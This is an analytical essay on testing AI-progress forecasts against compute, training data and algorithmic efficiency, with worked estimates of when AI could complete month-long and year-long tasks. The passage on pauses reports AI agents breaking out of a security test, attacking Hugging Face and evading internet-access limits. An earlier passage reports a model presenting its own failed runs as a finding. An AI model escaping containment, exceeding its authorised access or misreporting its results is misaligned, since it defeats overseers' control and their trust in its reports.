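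Revenue from capable AI could relieve several of these bottlenecks by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in a larger version of their model, in which progress can accelerate even if the research loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone. But progress would still depend on more compute, and the new chips would take time to make and install and be subject to the limits in the section on compute.

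### What the laboratories report

Every figure in this table is self-reported. The best information about automated research comes from the companies doing it, and outsiders can check very little of that information.

| Company's own measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
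| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI for internal coding | Level six months earlier | 100 times as large, July 2026 |

The first two rows come from Chan and colleagues and the others from Cunningham and colleagues. All five measures rose quickly, but none measures how fast algorithms improved. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many useful discoveries. Judging by its figure, OpenAI thought AI coding was a better use of scarce chips than whatever it gave up. The figure also means that research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match,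 the return on research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the loop is further from sustaining itself.

The 26% figure is the closest to what Tadepalli's model needs. Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining tasks determine how fast research goes. If AI could do only that 26%, research capacity could rise at most 2.2-fold under Tadepalli's formula, or 1.35-fold with a *σ* of 0. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

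Chan and colleagues are more optimistic than Cunningham and colleagues about what happens once AI can do all of the research. Using estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return on research effort, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. This doesn't contradict the finding that the loop is too weak at present, because today's AI does only part of the work. But the result depends heavily on there being no other bottleneck, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs.

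The latest outside figure is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If correct, it is better evidence than the share of code that AI writes, because it concerns the pace of progress. But Anthropic's compute was also growing rapidly, so the estimate doesn't show whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips. A clearer test would be whether a developer's algorithms kept improving just as fast through a year or two in which its compute for experiments hardly grew.

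## How the check goes wrong

An analyst can count chips, text and efficiency gains correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In late 2024, for example, many people decided that language models had nearly stopped improving.

### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024, news outlets reported that leading developers' newest large models had improved less than the developers had hoped. *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, a blog post from the following month, attributed the field's rapid progress to resources that other people had built up for other reasons. The internet supplied the data, including Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages that provided 60% of GPT-3's training data. Video games paid for three decades of improvement in graphics chips, which suited machine learning so well that AlexNet's creators needed only two $500 gaming cards. The post argued that developers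 had used up these resources in a few years and that no other industry had anything similar to offer. It concluded that large language models (LLMs) had "hit a wall" and that further gains would be slow.

This was in effect a triad check of data and compute, and much of it was reasonable. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) agrees that progress from larger pretraining runs had stalled. The mistake was assuming that developers would keep using chips and data in the same way. OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, in September. The blog's author acknowledged that o1 did better by many measures, but took the growing interest in such systems as a sign that ordinary models had stalled. Over the next year, reasoning models repeatedly set records, and progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's study of acceleration.

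The sign of this mistake is a conclusion about AI as a whole drawn from evidence about one stage of development. For example, disappointing results from larger pretraining runs reveal little about reinforcement learning. By Ord's rough figures, reinforcement learning at the time added only about 1% to the cost of training a model, so developers could increase its compute a hundredfold and only double the total cost.

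An analyst can avoid this mistake by repeating the check separately for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and looking for any stage that developers have barely begun to expand. This was possible in 2024 without unusual foresight, because OpenAI's announcement of o1 included one chart showing scores rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and another showing them rising with more inference. Nobody can list every method that researchers might discover, so the analyst should also state which methods a shortage applies to. The claim that developers will run short of text for pretraining can remain true even if a new method keeps AI progress going.

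### Equal gains at growing cost

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI must be getting much more capable because its inputs are growing quickly. On many tests, equal gains need equal multiples of compute:

score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*

Here *C* is compute, *a* is the score at one unit of compute, and *b* is the number of points each tenfold increase in compute adds. If *b* is 10, going from 1 unit to 10 adds 10 points, and so does going from 10 to 100, but the second gain takes ten times as much additional compute.

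Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute. A developer whose compute quadruples each year gains 0.6*b* every year. A developer that starts with one data centre and adds an identical one each year gains 0.30*b* in the first year, 0.18*b* in the second and 0.12*b* in the third. Both could truthfully report each year that their compute had never been larger, even though the second developer's progress is slowing.

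In *Scaling AI*, a 2023 report, CSET used programs written by AI to show how severe diminishing returns can be. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. The projected share was about 80% for a budget of $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion. Beyond $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending would remove about a fifth of the remaining failures, so halving them would take roughly a thousand times as much money.

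CSET also saw early signs that these returns were discouraging developers from building ever-larger models. Growth in the compute of the largest runs appeared to be slowing, and people who downloaded free models often preferred medium-sized ones. The slowdown didn't last. Training compute still more than quadruples each year in the longer record that Hobbs and colleagues use. CSET was right, however, to warn readers not to rely on its projections alone. Record pass rates were already above the projections because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

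A small gain in a score can also matter a great deal. If errors accumulate over a long task, as in LeCun's calculation, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% reliability per step would look trivial on a test of single steps but would double the length of task an AI can do. CSET similarly suggested that small improvements might "unlock" valuable or dangerous abilities.

This mistake is easy to spot in a forecast that goes straight from FLOP or numbers of chips to the jobs that AI will do. Such a forecast lacks a measured relation between the input and some ability, and evidence that the ability is enough for the work in question.

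### What it costs to scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the method that got developers past the wall, also has diminishing returns. Ord estimated them from OpenAI's charts for o1, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. That increase raised the score from about 20% to 80% when used for inference, and from about 33% to 66% when used for reinforcement learning.

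The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute for inference or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later results for o3, the successor to o1, fit this estimate fairly well. A 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute across the two models raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%.

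Ord then compared both methods with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. Other researchers had estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Ord attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt. For the same compute, reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information as predicting text does.

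The early gains took little compute only because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. In this table, pretraining always takes one unit of compute, and each row uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as the row above.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
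| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that each row improves the model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. Going from the first row to the third only doubles the cost of training, but the next two rows multiply it by 50. A chart that xAI published in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord calculated that a further millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

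That leaves inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In one of Ord's examples, most of a reasoning model's advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. Ord concludes in the preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that most further gains from this approach will require longer reasoning and therefore higher running costs.

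Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs will last. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability appears to fall very roughly five- to tenfold each year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

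Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers. Better training methods could make the line steeper. In one experiment, run with far less compute than OpenAI used, a newer method produced more than twice the slope of a standard one. If a similar improvement carried over to leading models, a gain the size of a GPT generation would take a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute rather than a millionfold one. With that compute growing fourfold a year, the increase would take five years instead of ten.

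More recent results give some support to Epoch AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On another test it did better with 22% fewer tokens. These figures are OpenAI's own and don't show how much reinforcement learning the new model needed. But if they are right, developers can still improve their models without making each answer longer.

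Ord's calculation is a strong objection to forecasts that extend the gains of 2024 and 2025 without allowing for their unusually low cost. It is a weaker argument for a stall, because the millionfold figure depends on training methods staying the same, and they changed in 2024.

### Test scores and acceptable work

Even a reliable curve relating compute to test scores does not show whether a model can do a job. Epoch AI has tried to find out by giving models tasks that its own staff do and judging the results as it would judge an employee's work. In an earlier attempt, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In a larger test in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

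*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A reviewer would have rejected or revised the work on every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better at well-defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement.

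*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, and again none met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI published this result on 17 November, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with improved scores for professional work.

Test scores tend to overstate what models can do on other tasks, partly because researchers prefer to build tests they can score automatically. *benchmarking real work*, a post on LessWrong, argues that models are unusually good at such tasks because they can often check their own progress and because the tasks make good training environments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents are also weak at research without a fixed goal, though its researchers call their findings tentative.

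A result of "none met the standard" is not evidence of a stall. Suppose an acceptable piece of work must meet 20 independent requirements. A model that meets each one 65% of the time would produce acceptable work about once in 5,500 attempts. At 90% it would succeed in 12% of attempts, and at 97% in 54%. Most of the improvement would happen before anyone saw much acceptable work. The choice of tasks also hides some progress, because Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

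The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Better software for running the models contributed to the rise. An analyst can use results like these to check a forecast before its end date. If a forecaster expects AI to do most computer-based work by 2030, the share of acceptable projects should be rising steeply well before then.

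### Pauses, laws and recessions

Progress can also slow while every input remains available. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, after its agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

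Neither company had run out of chips, data or ideas. OpenAI's researchers had built and tested GPT-6.1 Astra, but an analyst who looked only at public releases could have mistaken its absence for evidence of a shortage. The interruption was also short. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and IBTimes UK dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, so the gap was less than seven weeks.

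A pause can delay a forecast by less than its own length. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. It stops all training and experiments for six months, but its new data centres keep opening. When it resumes, it has twice as much compute as before and has lost only half a year of efficiency gains, a factor of √3. At the usual twelvefold growth in effective compute, making up for that takes:

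ln √3 / ln 12 ≈ 0.22 years

The six-month pause therefore delays progress by less than three months. The delay would be longer if investors lost confidence and stopped paying for data centres. A permanent legal limit on the size of training runs would cause a much larger forecasting error, because the compute in each run would stop growing no matter how many chips the developer owned.

Some outside events do affect AI progress through the inputs. A war could close chip factories, and a recession could cut off the money for new ones. In November 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter edition, linked to the previous day's headline that the Nasdaq 100 share index had lost about $1.8 trillion in value after votes on data centres. One headline is weak evidence, and share prices can recover quickly. But if voters block data centres or investors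 lose confidence in them, compute will eventually grow more slowly.

The analyst can tell these cases apart by asking whether more chips, more data or a better algorithm would have ended the delay. Such resources would help a developer that couldn't build a data centre, but not one that had decided its model was unsafe to train.

A check should list the outside events that a forecast assumes won't happen. Some forecasters do this themselves, as the AI Futures Project did when it excluded deliberate slowdowns by governments. The list matters more for distant dates. If such events had a 5% chance each year of stopping progress for a long time, the chance of avoiding such a stop would be 86% over three years but only 63% over nine. The 5% is invented for the example. Nobody has a reliable figure, which is a good reason to keep this risk separate from the test of the inputs.

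### When "algorithms" explain everything

Critics can fairly object that the framework of data, compute and algorithms can be made to fit any outcome, so it doesn't predict which one will happen. After progress hit a wall in 2024, someone defending the framework could explain the disappointing models by a shortage of text and the success of reasoning models by better algorithms. If reasoning models had failed, the same person could have blamed a shortage of ideas.

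Ho, Denain and colleagues separated the effect of methods from that of compute with the formula *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. With their estimate of 0.168 for *k*, a fourfold increase in compute alone should raise capability by 0.23. If capability actually rises by 0.5, the analyst can conclude that *b* rose by 0.27. If it rises by only 0.1, the analyst can conclude that *b* fell by 0.13. The formula fits both results exactly because nobody measures *b* directly. Economists have the same problem when they measure a country's technological progress as the growth left over after counting workers and machines.

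Crediting a surprise to algorithms can also hide the contribution of compute. Ord found that most of the initial improvement in reasoning models came from letting them reason for longer, which takes compute, though many people regard these models as an algorithmic advance. The new training made the longer reasoning useful, so both inputs deserve some credit. Their shares depend on whether the analyst compares models that use the same compute per question, so an analyst who chooses the comparison after seeing the result can assign the credit to either input.

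In one sense, the objection is too demanding, because the triad is a way of sorting causes, and a list of causes can't be true or false in the way a forecast can. A household's accounts always balance too, but the family can still use them to work out whether it can afford a house. The forecaster's claims about how fast each input will grow and what that growth will achieve should be open to refutation. Because Cotra wrote down a rate of 30% a year for algorithmic progress, Crox could later show that it was wrong. Villalobos and colleagues published a date for running out of text, so readers could see when the researchers had to move it.

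The remedy is to write down what would count as a shortage before the results arrive. For the capability formula, that means predicting *b*. If *b* keeps rising by 0.297 a year, as it did in the data that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, capability should rise by about 0.53 when compute increases fourfold. A rise of 0.1 would then count against the forecast, even if someone later found an explanation for it.

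A definition of a compute shortage should include prices as well as quantities. An analyst might call compute short if the leading developers' supply grows less than threefold a year for two years while chip rental prices rise. If growth slows and prices fall, developers probably don't want more chips at the current price, just as airlines didn't want faster aircraft. Without the price condition, the analyst could mistake this weak demand for a shortage.

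Developers could make such tests easier by publishing consistent measurements. In *AI #196*, Zvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time, and has called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI proposed the measure for pacing AI development, but outsiders could also use it to predict next year's figure and check whether they were right. Companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text, because some writing is much easier to predict. Perplexity also wouldn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, so it couldn't have settled the argument of 2024 by itself.

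### Energy, money and talent

Counting electricity, money or skilled researchers as separate inputs makes it easy to count the same delay twice. Some people would add them to the triad because developers can't make progress without them, but the case for keeping three inputs is that these others act through compute, data and algorithms. If a shortage of power stations sets a forecast back by a year, the chips left idle by that shortage don't add another year.

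Money is the strongest candidate for an addition to the check, because developers spend it on every other input. Suppose a developer has $100 billion for next year and needs $80 billion for compute, $15 billion for data and $15 billion for staff. It can afford each of these alone, so an analyst who tests the inputs one at a time will find no shortage. But together they cost $110 billion, so the developer will have to cut something. A funding shortfall can also give early warning, since developers commit money years before a data centre opens. A check that runs beyond the next few years should therefore include a separate budget covering all three inputs.

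The case for testing energy separately is weaker. Energy can be the bottleneck, but it affects AI progress almost entirely through compute. An analyst who includes power in the compute test, with its own growth rate and construction time, gains nothing by also testing it on its own.

Whether a forecaster should count talent separately from data, compute and algorithms depends on who does the research. While people do most of it, the number of good researchers can limit algorithmic progress even when compute for experiments is plentiful, and training more takes years. The AI Futures Model therefore treats human researchers as a separate quantity. Once AI can do the same work, a developer can get more research labour by running more copies of a model, so a shortage of talent becomes a shortage of chips. Forecasters who expect that change should say which year they expect it, because until then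 the forecast depends on how many people the developers can hire.

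## A complete check, worked through, and the verdicts others have reached

Suppose a forecaster extends the trend in METR's time horizons and predicts that AI will soon complete software tasks that take a skilled person a month. To check the forecast, an analyst first has to determine the trend's current level and growth rate.

### The starting point and the pace

A working month is about 167 hours. In spring 2026, METR's record stood at about 16 hours, after it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace since 2024, this would take about 14 months, so AI would manage month-long tasks in mid-2027. At the earlier pace of one every seven months, it would take 24 months, until spring 2028.

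The 16 hours is only a rough starting point. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking these results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. The best models were succeeding at so many of the tasks that few were left to measure their improvement.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour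 horizon needs 2.1 doublings to reach a working month. If we count from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the forecast date becomes April 2027.

The old and new starting points are fairly consistent. A horizon of 16 hours in April, doubling every four months, would have reached 38 hours by September, close to the reported "about a work week". Doubling every seven months, it would have reached only 26 hours. This favours the faster pace, although the work-week figure is rounded and second-hand.

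The doubling time of METR's horizons is better established than their length. The horizons are based on human completion times, which are uncertain because people take different amounts of time and some fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the forecast date by about five months at four months per doubling. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also bias the doubling time.

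METR's own revisions have had effects of a similar size. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a difference of almost four months over 3.4 doublings. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and would delay the date by just over a month.

Choosing the wrong period for the trend causes a much larger error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, extrapolates from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings at 218 days each put month-long tasks 4.8 years after o1's release, in the second half of 2029. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives 2.7 years, or about mid-2027.

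### What each input has to do by mid-2027

The forecast implicitly keeps every input on its past trend, so the table uses the growth rates from earlier sections: fourfold a year for training compute, threefold for algorithmic efficiency, and twofold for pretraining text.

| Input | Growth needed in 14 months | Growth needed in 24 months | Likely supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.8-fold | 15-fold | Enough until about the end of 2028 |
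| Pretraining text | 2.2-fold | 3.9-fold | Enough until about 2028 |
| Examples of month-long work | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has counted them |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5-fold | 8.7-fold | Plausible for two or three years |

The leading developers can still get the compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the growth rates in the section on compute, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will together have about half of the world's chips by mid-2027 and nearly three-quarters by spring 2028. If Google and Meta also tried to grow fourfold, the five would need more than 90% by mid-2027, so some would have to grow more slowly. But the forecast is about the best model available, so only one developer has to sustain the growth.

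Text is unlikely to run short in time to affect this forecast. The largest training run of 2027 would need about 100 trillion tokens if developers spent all its compute on pretraining, and Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of text is 300 trillion. The scarcity of long tasks to train on is harder to judge. The trend up to tasks that take a work week suggests developers have coped with it so far, but a month-long task is four times as long.

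For algorithms, the main question is whether companies can add enough research effort to keep efficiency tripling for another year. Their own models now contribute some of that effort. Horizons have reached tens of hours, the level at which Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research. That would shorten the wait until AI can complete month-long tasks.

METR has examined much the same period from inside a developer. It studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks,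 as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development). The finding agrees with the public figures on chips and text but adds little independent evidence.

### If the inputs grow half as fast

The analyst should still check how sensitive the date is to a shortage. Suppose every input's growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, so that each year compute doubles instead of quadrupling and efficiency grows 1.7-fold instead of tripling. If the horizon's growth slows in proportion, its doubling time rises from four months to eight. Going from 16 hours to 167 then takes about 27 months, which moves the date from mid-2027 to summer 2028.

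That calculation assumes the slowdown began in spring 2026, which it evidently didn't. If it begins in January 2027 instead, the horizon doubles from 40 hours in September 2026 to about 80 hours by the end of the year. The last doubling takes eight and a half months at the slower pace, so the horizon reaches a month in September 2027, four months later than if the four-month pace had continued. In practice the delay might be even shorter, since developers would release models they had trained before the slowdown.

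A slowdown that begins at the end of 2028 would not delay what this forecast predicts. It would matter only if the forecast had already proved wrong for some other reason.

### How closely the horizon follows compute

"If the horizon follows" is a large assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give an argument for it. Their model has two equations:

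*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A* / d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) *E*^*λ*

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The first equation makes the horizon depend only on effective compute. The second is the equation for research progress that Tadepalli used, with experimental compute in place of research effort. As before, *β* reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and *λ* reflects how much extra experiments help.

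Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. When experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Efficiency then grows *λ* / *β* times as fast as experimental compute, on a logarithmic scale. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, and *g* is the growth rate of that total, then:

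growth of horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ* / *β*) × *g*

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* was constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

They estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ* / *β*. With these values, if compute quadruples each year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, which nearly matches the seven-month trend of those years. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

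To test whether *γ* is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so differences between them should come from compute. For most comparisons, they estimated horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, and 95% after they allowed for some models having an inefficient balance of parameters and training text. However, the horizon levelled off slightly at the top, and the test covered only two families.

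### The delays they found, and the assumptions behind them

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information had reported. They assumed that the price of compute would keep falling at its past rate, and that compute would grow after 2030 at the same rate as between 2029 and 2030. In this projection, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

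| Milestone | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the doublings they need come after it. If the horizon's doubling time doubles at the end of 2028, a milestone originally due six months after that arrives six months late, and one originally due three years after arrives three years late.

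In the last row, *γ* falls as compute grows, which the slight levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results suggests may happen. A developer then needs much more compute to reach each milestone, so more of the growth has to happen during the slow years. Whitfill and colleagues regard their main delay estimates as a lower bound if returns do diminish.

Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple version. The simple version treats compute as the only input to research, so it rules out AI researchers accelerating progress through software alone. Whitfill and colleagues say it applies only until such an acceleration begins.

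AI progress has already outpaced the projected dates. If the time horizon doubles every seven months and reaches a month in 2029, it reaches a work week around 2028, but METR's update suggests that it got there in 2026. The proportional relation between compute growth and horizon growth is also in doubt. When the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, its growth became 1.75 times as fast. For compute to have caused this in fixed proportion, it would have had to grow about 11-fold a year, and it didn't. Developers were also moving much of their compute to reinforcement learning, which the model doesn't account for.

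METR's study of Anthropic raises a similar problem. METR estimated a doubling in speed there, but the true figure could be anything from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, as METR believes, Whitfill and colleagues left out an input to research.

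This is disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. Until there is better evidence, the proportional rule is best treated as the pessimistic end of a range. At the optimistic end, algorithms keep improving at their old rate regardless of compute.

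### A forecast that reaches 2032

The resources needed for the forecast of month-long tasks are easy to supply because its date is so near. Now suppose a more cautious forecaster believes the four-month doubling time was a temporary effect of reinforcement learning and expects a return to seven months. This forecaster also sets a harder milestone, a year-long project of 2,000 hours with 80% reliability. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models could do three-hour tasks at that reliability in September 2026. The milestone is therefore 9.4 doublings away, which at seven months each takes about five and a half years, until early 2032.

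Someone sceptical of benchmarks could reach much the same date for a more modest milestone. Naam calculates that in real research, AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success at OpenAI, and tasks of about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would handle month-long research tasks at OpenAI in early 2032.

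Naam also thinks that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the trend. OpenAI's data only partly support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The success rate on the longer tasks in October was higher than the rate on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at 23% reliability more than doubled in seven months. Progress at 80% reliability, the level Naam uses, could still be slower, and the company's mix of tasks may have changed.

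If training compute grows fourfold a year, it would increase nearly 2,000-fold by early 2032, and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year would increase about 400-fold. At these rates, the supply of each input matters a great deal.

**Compute.** From about the end of 2028, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply, which has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Electricity may become a constraint around then too. The lower figure of 1.5-fold from 80,000 Hours reflects a limit in chip manufacturing. AI chips already use about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so their share can double only once more. After that, making more chips requires new factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. Those machines might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029, while the chips improve by 30% a year.

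**Data.** Even if developers use three-quarters of their training compute for reinforcement learning, the largest training run of 2032 will need about 1,600 trillion tokens of text, more than five times Epoch AI's central estimate of the available stock. The supply of examples of year-long work is even less certain than that of month-long work.

**Algorithms.** A 400-fold gain in efficiency would take about 11 times the research effort if the return on research is at the top of Tadepalli's range, and about 275 times if it matches his central estimate. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Growth at that pace until 2032 would multiply the workforce by about 24, which is enough for the 11-fold increase but far short of the 275-fold one. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then.

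Chips are therefore the first measured input to fall behind. To estimate the delay, let *c* and *a* be the annual growth factors for compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the horizon doubles every seven months when effective compute grows twelvefold a year, then in general:

doubling time = 7 months × ln 12 / ln(*c* × *a*)

Four doublings happen before the end of 2028, leaving 5.4. The table gives the milestone date for different growth rates from 2029. In one column algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and in the other their improvement slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

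| Growth of compute from 2029 | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | Early 2032 | Early 2032 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Late 2032 | Autumn 2033 |
| 1.5-fold a year | Early 2034 | Autumn 2039 |

The delay ranges from nine months to more than seven years, depending mostly on whether chip production can keep expanding and whether research can progress without more compute. Assuming diminishing returns to compute would make every delay longer.

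How fast the horizon grows before the shortage also matters. If it kept doubling every four months, seven of the 9.4 doublings would happen by the end of 2028 and the milestone would be due in autumn 2029. A slowdown to 2.5-fold growth in compute would then delay it by at most five months.

### Wording the result

A useful verdict names the first input to run short and the year, gives the delay as a range, and states what evidence would change it. The two checks give these results:

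| | Month-long tasks, 50% success | Year-long tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast date | Mid-2027 | Early 2032 |
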